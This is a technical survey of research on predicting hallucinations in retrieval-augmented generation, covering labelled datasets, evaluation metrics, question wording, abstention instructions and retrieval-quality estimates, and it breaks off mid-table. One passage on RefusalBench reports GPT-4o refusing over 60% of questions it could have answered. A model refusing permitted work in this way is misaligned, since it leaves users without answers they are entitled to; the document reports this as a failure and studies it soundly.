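# Predictors of hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation systems

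## How answers are drawn from retrieved documents, and when they count as unsupported

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for the pieces most relevant to a question and passes them to a large language model, which uses them to write an answer. Retrieval is meant to supply information missing from the model's training data, which stops at some date and leaves out private files. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the method in 2020, and it is now used in customer-support assistants, tutoring tools and search engines that reply in prose.

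Even with the right document in its input, a retrieval-augmented model sometimes writes things that the document does not support. This is usually called hallucination, though people use the word for several different faults. To identify unreliable answers, ideally before users see them, researchers have looked for warning signs in the wording of questions, in the retrieved documents and in the model's internal activity. Judging those signs requires some understanding of how the model produces an answer and when researchers count an answer as unsupported.

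### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot over its own guidebook pages, and a customer asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is. The company's software has already cut the pages into short passages. Retrieval scores each passage for closeness to the question, commonly by turning both into lists of numbers and comparing them. Ranking then sorts the passages, sometimes with a second, slower model that compares each leading candidate with the question in full. Only the top few passages go to the model that writes the answer. In *The HalluRAG Dataset*, Ridder and Schilling (2024) built inputs from one, three or five passages of 350 to 750 characters. A high score means that a passage resembles the question, but the passage may not contain the answer. A passage about ticket prices at the tower may well rank first. Researchers call a passage that is on the topic but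 lacks the answer a distractor.

Next the software combines everything into one text. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a typical template: the question, then an instruction to rely strictly on the three passages that follow, then the passages, and last a set sentence for the model to return if the passages lack the necessary information. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the notation of *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), tokens 1 to *q* are the question, tokens *q*+1 to *c* are the documents, and everything after *c* is the answer so far. Some systems put the instructions in a "system message" with special markers around it, but the markers are also tokens in the same sequence.

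The order of the parts of the prompt matters because each position in such a model can draw only on itself and the positions before it. In the template of Niu and colleagues, the documents come after the question, so what the model has computed by the end of the question cannot depend on them. Two of the three templates of Ridder and Schilling put the passages first, so the model processes the question with the documents already in its input. A measurement taken "at the question" can therefore reflect the documents in one system but not in another.

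*Prompt side* here means the question and the instructions together, and *documents* means the retrieved passages. The research literature uses terms more loosely, with "context" usually referring to the documents and "prompt" often referring to the entire assembled text. For instance, Ridder and Schilling call prompts "answerable" or "unanswerable" depending on whether one of the passages contains the answer, while the question stays the same. In the terms used here, that difference is a property of the documents.

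Then the model writes. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, express the whole process as a product of two probabilities:

P(answer | question) = P(documents | question) × P(answer | question, documents)

The retriever supplies the first factor and the language model the second, which is itself a product with one term per token:

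P(answer | question, documents) = P(a₁ | question, documents) × P(a₂ | a₁, question, documents) × …

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, often the most likely, and appends it to the text. After "The Eiffel Tower is" the model might give "330" a probability of 0.7 and "324" a probability of 0.2. No step checks the sentence against the documents, and a wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token. Niu and colleagues found that unsupported passages are more common towards the end of both answers to questions and news summaries. This is consistent with answers drifting further from the documents as they get longer, but does not establish that they do.

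### Unsupported and incorrect answers

An answer is *unsupported* if it contains at least one claim that the retrieved documents contradict or do not back. It is *incorrect* if it is false, or differs from the reference answer in a test, whatever the documents contain. An answer can have either fault, both or neither. For example, a new antenna raised the Eiffel Tower from 324 to 330 metres in 2022. If a system retrieves only a 2019 guidebook page that gives the old height, an answer of 324 metres is supported but incorrect, while 330 metres is correct but unsupported.

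| Height on the retrieved page | Answer | Supported? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 m | 330 m | Yes | Yes |
| 324 m (page from 2019) | 324 m | Yes | No |
| 324 m (page from 2019) | 330 m | No | Yes |
| 330 m | 300 m | No | No |

Niu and colleagues count unsupported statements as hallucinations even when they are true and seem harmless, like the answer of 330 metres given with the outdated page. They do so because models often get detailed facts wrong when supplying them from memory, and builders of these systems usually forbid them to do so. They also tagged the unsupported passages that might be true, so that others could treat them differently. These make up 13.5% of all unsupported passages in their data, and about 29% of those in answers to questions. A method that predicts their labels well is therefore predicting missing support, and may be noticeably worse at predicting falsehood.

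Other papers draw the same distinction in different terms. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) adopts an existing division between *faithfulness* hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the input, and *factuality* hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts. Ridder and Schilling use "closed-domain" hallucinations for statements not grounded in the supplied text, and stress that the definition does not depend on factual accuracy. A model that declines to answer makes no claim about the subject, so its response is neither unsupported nor incorrect, although abstaining is a different kind of failure when the documents contained the answer.

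### Three routes to an unsupported answer

The retrieved documents may lack the answer. If the question asks for a height and retrieval returns only the page on ticket prices, the model should abstain, because any height it gives would be unsupported. Researchers call documents *sufficient context* when they contain enough information for a definite answer.

A model can also misread a retrieved document. If the page gives 330 metres as the height of the tower and 116 metres as the height of its second floor, the model may report that the tower is 116 metres tall. In a real case reported by Niu and colleagues, a passage recommended 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and added that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks, but the model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks.

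What a model learned in training can also override a retrieved page that is clear and complete. A model whose training text mostly gave 324 metres may write 324 even when its input gives 330. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) base their method for detecting hallucinations on this effect. They conjecture that when the documents are relevant, correct and sufficient, an answer is more likely to be a hallucination the more the model relies on its internal knowledge relative to the documents.

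A check on the retrieved passages could in principle catch a gap in the documents before the model starts writing, but misreading and overriding can't be detected until generation begins. The routes also overlap, since a model that lacks a passage with the answer will often fill the gap from memory, and the finished answer seldom shows which route produced it. Hu and colleagues had people check claims made by seven models. The references contradicted 25% of claims when the models answered from memory, 13% when they had web pages of mixed quality, and 6% when they had an accurate text. The drop is only a rough guide to how much depends on the documents, because the three settings used different questions and tasks, but the remaining 6% occurred even though the models had an accurate text.

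### The parts of the model that researchers measure

Many predictors use numbers from inside the language model, which is usually a transformer. A transformer is a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta used throughout this research, has 32. At every layer, each token has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that carries what the model has computed about that position so far. Each layer adds to these numbers and passes the result on. After the last layer, a final step converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

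The additions come from two kinds of component. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier in the text. Each head computes a weight for every token up to the current one and adds a weighted blend of their contents to the current hidden state. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. Some heads mostly copy, so "330" in the documents raises the chance of "330" in the answer. *Feed-forward layers* work on one position at a time. They match the hidden state against a large set of learned patterns and add a stored list of numbers for each match, so researchers commonly treat them as where a model stores its knowledge. Sun and colleagues' detector uses attention heads to measure use of the documents and feed-forward layers to measure use of memory. They call these measures "intuitive proxies" and concede that they may not be exact.

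The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in 2020, gives a provisional next word from a middle layer. It takes the hidden state at that layer and applies the conversion normally used only at the last layer, which rescales the numbers, multiplies them by the output matrix, and turns the results into probabilities. For the Eiffel Tower answer, it might rank "324" highest after layer 20 and "330" highest after layer 32, or the reverse. Researchers can also compare the readings before and after a feed-forward layer and treat the difference as the amount of stored knowledge the layer added. One weakness of the technique is that training fits the output matrix to final hidden states, so the matrix may suit earlier ones poorly.

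### How researchers label answers

Testing a predictor requires a verdict on every answer. The most laborious method is to have people mark the exact stretches of text, or *spans*, that the documents do not support. Niu and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects. Two worked independently on each answer, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The two agreed 91.8% of the time at the answer level and 78.8% at the span level. The annotators also sorted spans into four types, by whether the span conflicted with the documents or only went beyond them, and whether it did so evidently or subtly. For example, a customer review in the input praised a restaurant's happy hour, and the model subtly went beyond it by adding that happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026)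 applies a strict rule that counts a whole answer as unsupported if it contains even one marked span of any type.

*Entailment models* need fewer resources to check an answer against the documents. They are small classifiers, trained on pairs of texts, that decide whether one text follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Hu and colleagues first have a language model break the answer into simple claims of the form (subject, relation, object). A checker then compares each claim with the documents, which small checkers have to process in pieces of about 200 tokens. A claim that the documents neither support nor contradict is labeled "neutral". It is unsupported by the definition above, but a contradiction rate does not include it.

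*Language-model judges* are large general models instructed to grade answers. For HalluRAG, Ridder and Schilling had GPT-4o answer whether each sentence conflicts with the source, is grounded in it, contains factual information, and lacks a clear answer. A fixed table converted the four yes-or-no replies into a label. On 274 sentences also labelled by people, GPT-4o agreed with them in 97.8% of cases. GPT-4-turbo did far worse when Niu and colleagues asked it to find the unsupported answers in their test set. It caught 97.9% of them, but more than half of the answers it flagged were supported. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, addresses the limits of existing detectors with FaithJudge, a judge that has human-labelled examples in its input. Errors in the labels affect every result based on them.

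### RAGTruth, HalluRAG and Dolly (AC)

Most evidence about internal predictors comes from a handful of labelled collections, and three of them recur.

For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues had each of six models from 2023 answer 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions, summarise 943 news articles, and write short descriptions of restaurants and nightlife venues from 1,033 records. The share of unsupported answers was 29.1% for questions, 29.8% for summaries and 68.6% for the business descriptions. Part of the last figure is due to an annotation convention. When a field in the record was empty, models often wrote that the restaurant lacked the feature, and the annotators counted this as unsupported. Such cases make up 59% of GPT-4's unsupported spans in the task.

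The models differed even more. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports rates on the question-answering part from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. The collection is still in use, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is another recent paper that tests on it.

HalluRAG controls for knowledge the models stored during training. Ridder and Schilling collected Wikipedia sentences whose references all date from after 22 February 2024, when the models they studied had already been trained, and had GPT-4o write a question for each. The models received every question twice, once with the passage that answers it and once with an unrelated passage. Since the models could not have learned the facts in training, a correct answer had to come from the documents or from luck. About 21% of the sentences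 from Llama-2-7B and about 10% of those from Mistral-7B counted as hallucinated.

These rates include sentences that give no clear answer, which the labelling table counts as hallucinated if the passage with the answer was present. The label therefore covers both excessive caution and invention, and a classifier trained on HalluRAG learns to detect a mixture of the two.

Dolly (AC), where AC stands for "accurate context", is much smaller. Its data come from the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, who took 100 examples from the open collection databricks-dolly-15k, covering summarising, answering from a given text and extracting information. The 6% contradiction rate above is for the seven models they tested on these examples. Sun and colleagues tested other models, so they had three annotators with graduate-level qualifications check the new answers by hand. They do not report how many answers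 there were or how many were unsupported, so a result on Dolly (AC) deserves less weight than one on RAGTruth.

| Dataset | Size | Models that wrote the answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 17,790 answers to 2,965 inputs | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B, Llama-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 43.1% of answers unsupported |
| HalluRAG | 19,731 sentences | Llama-2 (7B, 13B), Mistral-7B | 9% to 22% of sentences, by model and version |
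| Dolly (AC) | 100 inputs | At first GPT-4, GPT-3.5, InstructGPT, Claude 2, Llama-2-70B, Falcon-40B, Alpaca-7B; later Llama-2 (7B, 13B), Llama-3-8B | 6% of claims contradicted (first group) |

### Rates for newer models

These models are all old. For newer ones, the best-known regularly updated count of hallucinations is the leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software and hallucination detectors. Each model is told to summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, using only the given passage. Vectara's own classifier scores every summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara excludes refusals from the calculation, so a model could lower its rate by declining the hard articles. Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model answered.

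When the current version of the test launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, newly released and far more capable, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The leaderboard lags behind new releases. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a blog post based on a May snapshot, lists Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models still missing. FaithJudge's rates for models from 2024 and 2025 are in a similar range to those from Vectara's classifier. In the selection shown on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), they range from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

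General ability evidently predicts faithfulness poorly on this kind of task. However, the leaderboard figures do not apply directly to RAG systems, because a model that summarises one supplied article faces no retrieval errors, and the article can hardly lack the answer. The test therefore leaves out one of the three routes.

### Measuring how well a predictor works

A predictor gives each answer a risk score. The most common measure of its quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. For example, if three bad answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one bad and one good answer. The bad answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three good ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The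 bad answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Ties count as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A predictor can get a respectable AUROC on RAGTruth from the task alone. Suppose it ignores the answer and the documents, and gives every business description a 1 and everything else a 0. By the counts of Niu and colleagues, 56% of the unsupported answers and 19% of the supported ones would score 1, for an AUROC of 0.68. The AUROC is also 0.68 on Llama-2-7B's answers alone. A method with an AUROC in the low 0.7s on the pooled data may therefore predict little better than the task does.

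AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of flagged answers are bad across thresholds that catch anywhere from a few to all of the bad answers. Random guessing scores about the share of bad answers in the data. On RAGTruth's questions, that would be 0.04 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for Llama-2-7B, so AUPRC values from different models are hard to compare.

Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings of the same items are, such as answers ranked by retrieval score and by number of unsupported claims. It runs from −1 to 1. An odds ratio is the odds of a bad answer when a question has some feature, divided by the odds when it does not. If 20% of answers are bad with the feature and 10% without it, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25.

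## What the wording of questions and instructions predicts

Checking the question takes the least computation, since the check can run before retrieval starts. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026), from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, is the largest test of what such a check could find. It covers 369,837 questions from 13 public question-answering datasets. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, tagged every question as having or lacking each of 17 features that might help or hinder a human reader. Other software measured the length, the number of clauses and the depth of the sentence structure.

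GPT-4o also supplied the answers. It may have memorised benchmark questions in their original wording, so Watson and colleagues had it answer six paraphrases of each question. They scored each answer against the dataset's reference answer, with 60% of the weight on a language-model judge and the rest on two measures of textual overlap. They called a question *safe* if none of the six answers was wrong, *borderline* if one to three were, and *risky* if four or more were.

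An ordinal regression relates the tags to this label, with Y = 0 for safe, 1 for borderline and 2 for risky:

log [ P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k) ] = τₖ − η, for k = 0 and 1

η = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + dataset effect + setting effect

Each x is 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The cutpoints τ₀ and τ₁ are the boundaries between the labels. A feature with coefficient β multiplies the odds of a worse label by e^β, and the model assumes the same multiplier at both boundaries. For lack of specificity, β is 0.868, so the odds ratio is 2.38.

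| Feature | Example or meaning | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | "Tell me about Tesla." | 2.38 |
| Clause complexity | Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 |
| Negation | "Which vaccines are not mRNA-based?" | 1.36 |
| Anaphora | A "he" or "it" that refers to nothing in the question | 1.24 |
| Rare words | "What does heteroscedasticity mean?" | 1.10 |
| Presupposition | "When did the CEO admit the fraud?" | 1.06 |
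| Named entities | Any person, place, organisation or product | 1.01 |
| Clear intention | "Summarize the article in three bullets." | 0.85 |
| Answerability | "Who wrote The Road?" | 0.33 |

Suppose 20% of questions without a given feature are risky, which is odds of 0.25. Lack of specificity would raise the odds to 0.60, a probability of about 37%. Answerability would lower the odds to 0.083, a probability of about 8%. Rare words and superlatives, which can trouble human readers, made little difference.

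### How far the odds ratios carry over to retrieval

The published ratios come from a version of the regression without the dataset and setting effects, so they also reflect large differences between datasets. The risky share was 8.0% for questions that came with a passage, 23.1% for multiple-choice questions and 44.5% for open questions without a passage or answer choices. All the questions with a passage came from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. When GPT-4o answered SQuAD questions without the passage, they were among the riskiest in the study.

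The setting, meaning whether a question came with a passage, with answer options or with neither, was probably a better predictor than any single feature in the table. The published counts and rank correlations allow an estimate using a version of AUROC that compares pairs of questions with different labels. Setting scores about 0.65 on this measure, and lack of specificity scores about 0.59. Answerability scores only about 0.55 despite its extreme odds ratio, because 93% of questions have the tag and it cannot distinguish among them.

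The study has two further limitations for RAG systems. Only the SQuAD questions with a passage, 23% of the total, resemble retrieval-augmented answering, and they already came with the right passage. The study also measured incorrect answers, not unsupported ones. It covers English questions and a single answering model, so the ratios may differ for newer models.

Answerability is also an awkward predictor because it depends partly on the documents, although the study treats it as a property of the question. GPT-4o was told to tag a question as answerable if the supplied context or widely known facts settle it. In a working RAG system, nobody knows when a question is asked whether the documents will contain the answer. For open questions, GPT-4o judged whether a fact was widely known and then had to recall it, so the tag may partly reflect what GPT-4o could recall.

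The results on sentence structure look contradictory. The clause-complexity tag raises the odds of a worse label by 76%, while a higher clause count (odds ratio 0.77) and greater length (0.81) lower them. These features overlap heavily, and a regression can divide the effect between them in odd ways. The length measure may also offer a simpler explanation. Watson and colleagues describe it as covering the question and its context together, in which case long inputs would mostly be the ones with a passage, which carry less risk. Among open questions, risk rose with length.

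Watson and colleagues ran an overlap check to see which features might be worth changing. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a question has it, given the question's other features, dataset and setting. They then compared otherwise similar questions with and without the feature. After this adjustment, which includes the dataset, lack of specificity still raised the risky share by 20 to 21 percentage points, clause complexity by 8 to 10, and anaphora by 6 to 7. They describe only the first two as well-supported features to change. They found too few comparable questions to estimate an effect for negation, answerability or clear intention.

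They also refitted the regression repeatedly, leaving out one dataset each time. The main coefficients kept their signs and roughly their order of size, so no single dataset produces the pattern. This supports the direction of the effects, but it doesn't test how well the regression would rank questions from a new source. Asking "Do you mean the company or the cars?" is a sensible response to "Tell me about Tesla", and the overlap check makes a benefit plausible. But nobody rewrote vague questions and measured the improvement, so the size of the benefit in a RAG system is unknown.

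### Rewording can change the documents

The wording of a question also matters because the retriever uses it to search. Someone who asks for "the height of the iron tower in Paris" may get different passages from someone who asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is, so the model answers from different evidence. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured this in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, a study of *prompt multiplicity*, their term for prompts that give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Their measure, *ambiguity*, is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers.

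One of their tests was Wiki-FACTOR, where a model picks the true continuation of a Wikipedia text from several options. Across ten automatic paraphrases, the accuracy of each of 16 older models had a standard deviation of only 0.8 to 1.5 points. Yet each model changed its answer at least once on 37% to 48% of the items. Reporting only average accuracy would hide nearly all of these changes.

Ganesh and colleagues then added retrieval with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question. They sorted the items by whether each model's answers with retrieval were consistently correct, consistently wrong, or unstable. An item was unstable if two randomly chosen paraphrases led to the same answer less than 80% of the time. In each group, they counted the items for which at least one paraphrase retrieved a different document.

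| Answers with retrieval | Document changed, Wiki-FACTOR | Document changed, FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently correct | 24–29% | 80–92% |
| Consistently wrong | 42–46% | 85–91% |
| Unstable | 69–75% | 88–95% |

On Wiki-FACTOR, unstable answers are strongly associated with rewordings that change the retrieved document. In one item about a bar owner in Florida, the model gave 1992 as the year he retired and corrected it to 1989 only for the paraphrases that retrieved the document with the correct year. On FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, rewording changed the document for almost every item, so a change does little to predict which answers will be unstable. For two of the 16 models, the association is reversed.

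These shares are high partly because a single change in ten paraphrases is enough to count. Ganesh and colleagues also did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and a method that matches words is bound to react to new ones. Retrieval still made the models correct more often overall. An unstable set of documents can be a warning sign, and a system can detect it before the model writes anything by rewording the question and searching again.

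Systems that retrieve by meaning are also sensitive to wording. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which the model decides whether to search. They asked 12 people to reword 600 questions and used software to generate more variants. For one 32-billion-parameter model, human rewording reversed the decision to search in up to 55% of cases. On questions that need several facts, spelling errors cut one system's accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6%. The accuracy of a version with a dense retriever, which compares numerical representations of meaning, fell from 59.2% to 45.8% with spelling errors and to 43.4% with the human rewrites.

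The artificial misspellings are heavy ("Who is ght childer ar the directer"), so ordinary typos would probably do less harm. The human rewrites are better evidence, and they did about as much harm as the misspellings. Larger models were more accurate but no less sensitive to wording. *Out of Style* (2025) had already found the same kind of compounding in conventional RAG, where a change in wording affects first the search and then the answer.

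### False premises and multi-part questions

Some questions can raise the risk of hallucination because of their content. A *false-premise* question assumes something untrue, such as "When did Gustave Smith's company finish the Eiffel Tower?" A *multi-hop* question requires a chain of facts. For example, to find the height of the tallest structure in the city that hosted the 2024 Olympics, a system must first identify the city.

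In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds with simple questions in the same RAG system. They built 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia sentences and the web pages those sentences cite. In 200 of the questions, they inserted a false premise, for instance by changing a surname or a date. The system retrieved five documents, and its prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" or "False premise question" where appropriate.

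| Model | Single-hop, correct | Multi-hop, correct | False premise, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 71.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.0% | 66.1% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.5% | 62.1% | 22.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 73.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4.1 scored nearly as well as GPT-5 on simple questions but almost never identified a false premise. The models that did better on false-premise questions all write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, although gpt-oss-120b does so too and scored only 14.5%. A reply of "I don't know" would also count as a failure on these questions, so the failures are not all unsupported answers.

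Models fail on multi-hop and false-premise questions for different reasons. On a scale from 0 to 100, Do and colleagues scored the retriever's ranking of relevant documents at 64.5 for simple questions, 59.2 for false-premise questions and 49.9 for multi-hop ones. Poor retrieval can therefore explain part of the loss on multi-hop questions. It hardly explains the sharp drop on false-premise questions, because the documents that would expose the error were usually about as easy to find as those for simple questions. The multi-hop figures come from only 62 questions, but all eight models tested did worse on them, by 7 to 21 points.

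A false premise would be a very useful predictor, but it is hard to detect from the wording alone. Watson and colleagues found an odds ratio of just 1.06 for presupposition, which appeared in 87% of their questions. Presuppositions are usually true, and a checker needs facts to identify the false ones. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) describes a checker that looks up the premise in a structured database. When the checker worked from the question's original wording, one model caught only 38% of the false premises, though its accuracy was 91% because most of the questions had no false premise. The same checker caught markedly more when the software first rewrote the question as a logical statement.

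### Rare subjects

Models know less about obscure people and places, so the rarity of a question's subject is a natural predictor of hallucination. The effect is large when the model answers without documents. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) groups Llama-3-8B's answers by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. About 5% of answers were correct in the least popular group, compared with 52% in the most popular. Popularity is still an imprecise predictor, since nearly half of the answers about the best-known subjects were wrong. Some of those errors drew on things the model had learned about the subject, and popularity doesn't help predict them.

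The tag for named entities in the study by Watson and colleagues had no effect, but it marks Paris and an unknown village the same way. A predictor has to measure how well known the name is, and the strength of that effect varies by model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on 600 subjects. The precision of Llama 4 Scout's statements stayed between 0.51 and 0.54 whether the subject was famous or obscure.

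Retrieval does not close the accuracy gap between common and rare subjects, even though it should help most with rare ones, where the model's stored knowledge is thinnest. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), a system that answers questions about pictures using retrieved text was 74.3% accurate for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views and 41.2% accurate for those with fewer than 100. A second system with a different design showed almost the same drop. Annotators who examined 1,200 failures found that the subject was missing from the collection in 26% of them, and that the retriever missed a subject that was there in another 12%. The model answered wrong despite having the right document in only 8%.

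Dense retrievers also struggle with unusual names. *RPDR* (2026) attributes this to training data. The retriever has seldom seen the rare part of a name, so it matches the common part, such as "John", and returns passages about other people who share it. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) likewise describes a systematic blind spot for uncommon subjects, and notes that older word-matching retrieval does much better on simple questions about them. Rarity thus predicts errors in RAG largely because retrievers tend to return the wrong documents for rare subjects. A system could estimate rarity from page views before searching, but after the search, the retrieved documents should be more informative. Researchers have also tried to estimate the language model's familiarity with a subject from its hidden states at the end of the question.

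### What instructions can change

The system's builder controls the instructions. A strict instruction limits the model to the documents, while a softer one lets it add stored knowledge. Strictness alone does not guarantee supported answers, since Niu and colleagues used a strict template and 29% of the answers to questions were still unsupported. They had no comparison group without the instruction, so their data do not show how much it helped.

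Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested three OpenAI models with and without an instruction to abstain, using only 50 questions. Ten were answerable from the supplied text. For the other 40, the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, and in ten of these the prompt also pressed for a confident answer. Without the instruction, the models gave answers they should have withheld in 30% to 50% of all cases. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no such answers, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo had an error rate of 6%.

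The instruction to abstain had the strongest effect when sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o-mini picked a side in all ten such cases without the instruction and in none with it. With the instruction, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten questions they could have answered. The samples are small, so even no failures in 40 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. The instruction's effect depends on how well the model follows instructions. In a further test of 100 questions with no documents, it made both newer models abstain every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo still answered 38 questions.

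Models do worse on larger and harder tests. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer and had language models introduce one of six defects, such as a missing fact, a contradiction, a false premise or an ambiguous word. They then told more than 30 models either to answer or to return a code naming the defect. With one document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the correct code in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the highest score of any model was 47.4%.

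Naming the defect is harder than noticing it, so these scores understate how often the models held back. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused. But it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, many of which contained a slight flaw that a careful reader could resolve. It would be close to useless for such questions, despite its low rate of unsupported answers. Any figure for the unsupported answers an abstention instruction prevents should be reported with the figure for good answers lost.

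Do and colleagues used a milder instruction, which only permitted the model to answer "I don't know", and it had a milder effect. GPT-5 declined 1.8% of questions when retrieval found all the relevant documents and 26.5% when it did not, while its rate of incorrect answers rose only slightly, from 15.5% to 18.1%. GPT-4.1 also declined far more often when relevant documents were missing, but its rate of incorrect answers rose from 22.4% to 31.0%.

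In all these tests, the model could in principle detect the problem from its input, because a fact was missing or two sources disagreed. A single misleading document contains no such sign. A model that follows an instruction to use only the documents will repeat the error, and its answer will be supported but incorrect. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) examines questions that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had answered correctly from memory. Misleading documents led the models to abandon correct answers, and accuracy fell steadily as the share of misleading documents grew. The models also expressed more confidence in their answers, even when only part of the retrieved text was false. If a strict instruction had any effect, it would make this worse, because it directs the model to disregard stored knowledge that contradicts the documents.

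## What retrieval scores, document text and model confidence predict

After the search, a system has the score and text of every retrieved document, as well as the wording of the question. Once the model has answered, the system also has the probability of each token in the answer. These signals are easy to collect, and researchers have tested all of them as warnings of bad answers.

### Estimating retrieval quality without labels

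*Query performance prediction* estimates how good search results are when nobody has marked the documents as relevant or irrelevant. The field is older than RAG, and most of its many methods build on a few simple ideas.

The simplest method uses the retrieval score of the top document. If even the best match for "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" scores poorly, the collection probably has no good passage on the subject.

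Other methods measure the spread of the scores. If the top five passages score 12, 7, 6, 6 and 5, one passage scores far higher than the others, and the standard deviation is about 2.5. Scores of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 7 have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which suggests that the retriever found nothing distinctive. A common version, NQC, divides the standard deviation by a score for the whole collection to make results easier to compare across questions.

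Another method, DenseQPP, measures how tightly the question and its top documents cluster. Dense retrievers compare texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that make each text a point in a space with many dimensions. DenseQPP computes the volume of the smallest box that contains the points for the question and its top documents. A small box means the documents are close to the question and to one another.

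These methods estimate relevance to the topic, so distractors can fool them by scoring well and clustering tightly.

### From retrieval quality to answer quality

*Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) tested whether such estimates also predict answer quality. The researchers used Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with short reference answers, and searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with three retrievers: BM25, which matches words; BM25 with its top 100 results re-sorted by a model called MonoT5; and E5, which compares embeddings. A compressed version of Llama-3-8B then answered each question in at most five words.

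They predicted two things, both based on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1:

answer quality = F1 with documents

gain from retrieval = F1 with documents − F1 without documents

Answer quality and the gain from retrieval can differ greatly. If the model answers correctly with and without documents, answer quality is 1 and the gain is 0. The gain is also 0 if the model answers wrongly both times.

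As well as five retrieval measures, they tested *answer perplexity*, which describes how unlikely the model found its own tokens on average. For an answer of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp[ −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N ]

An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a perplexity of about 1.4. If the model had been certain of every token, the perplexity would be 1. Dividing by N, the number of tokens, keeps long answers from looking uncertain just because they have more tokens. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses "perplexity" for the average before the exponential, which ranks answers in the same order.

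Tian and colleagues fitted linear regressions on 8,757 questions and tested them on another 3,610. The table gives the rank correlations with answer quality when the model received two documents. The researchers reversed the sign of perplexity, so a positive correlation for perplexity means that more confident answers tended to be better.

| Predictor | BM25 | BM25 with MonoT5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
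| Spread of scores | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Top score | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Tightness of embeddings | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| All five retrieval measures | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Answer perplexity | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Retrieval measures and answer perplexity | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Best larger set of predictors | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

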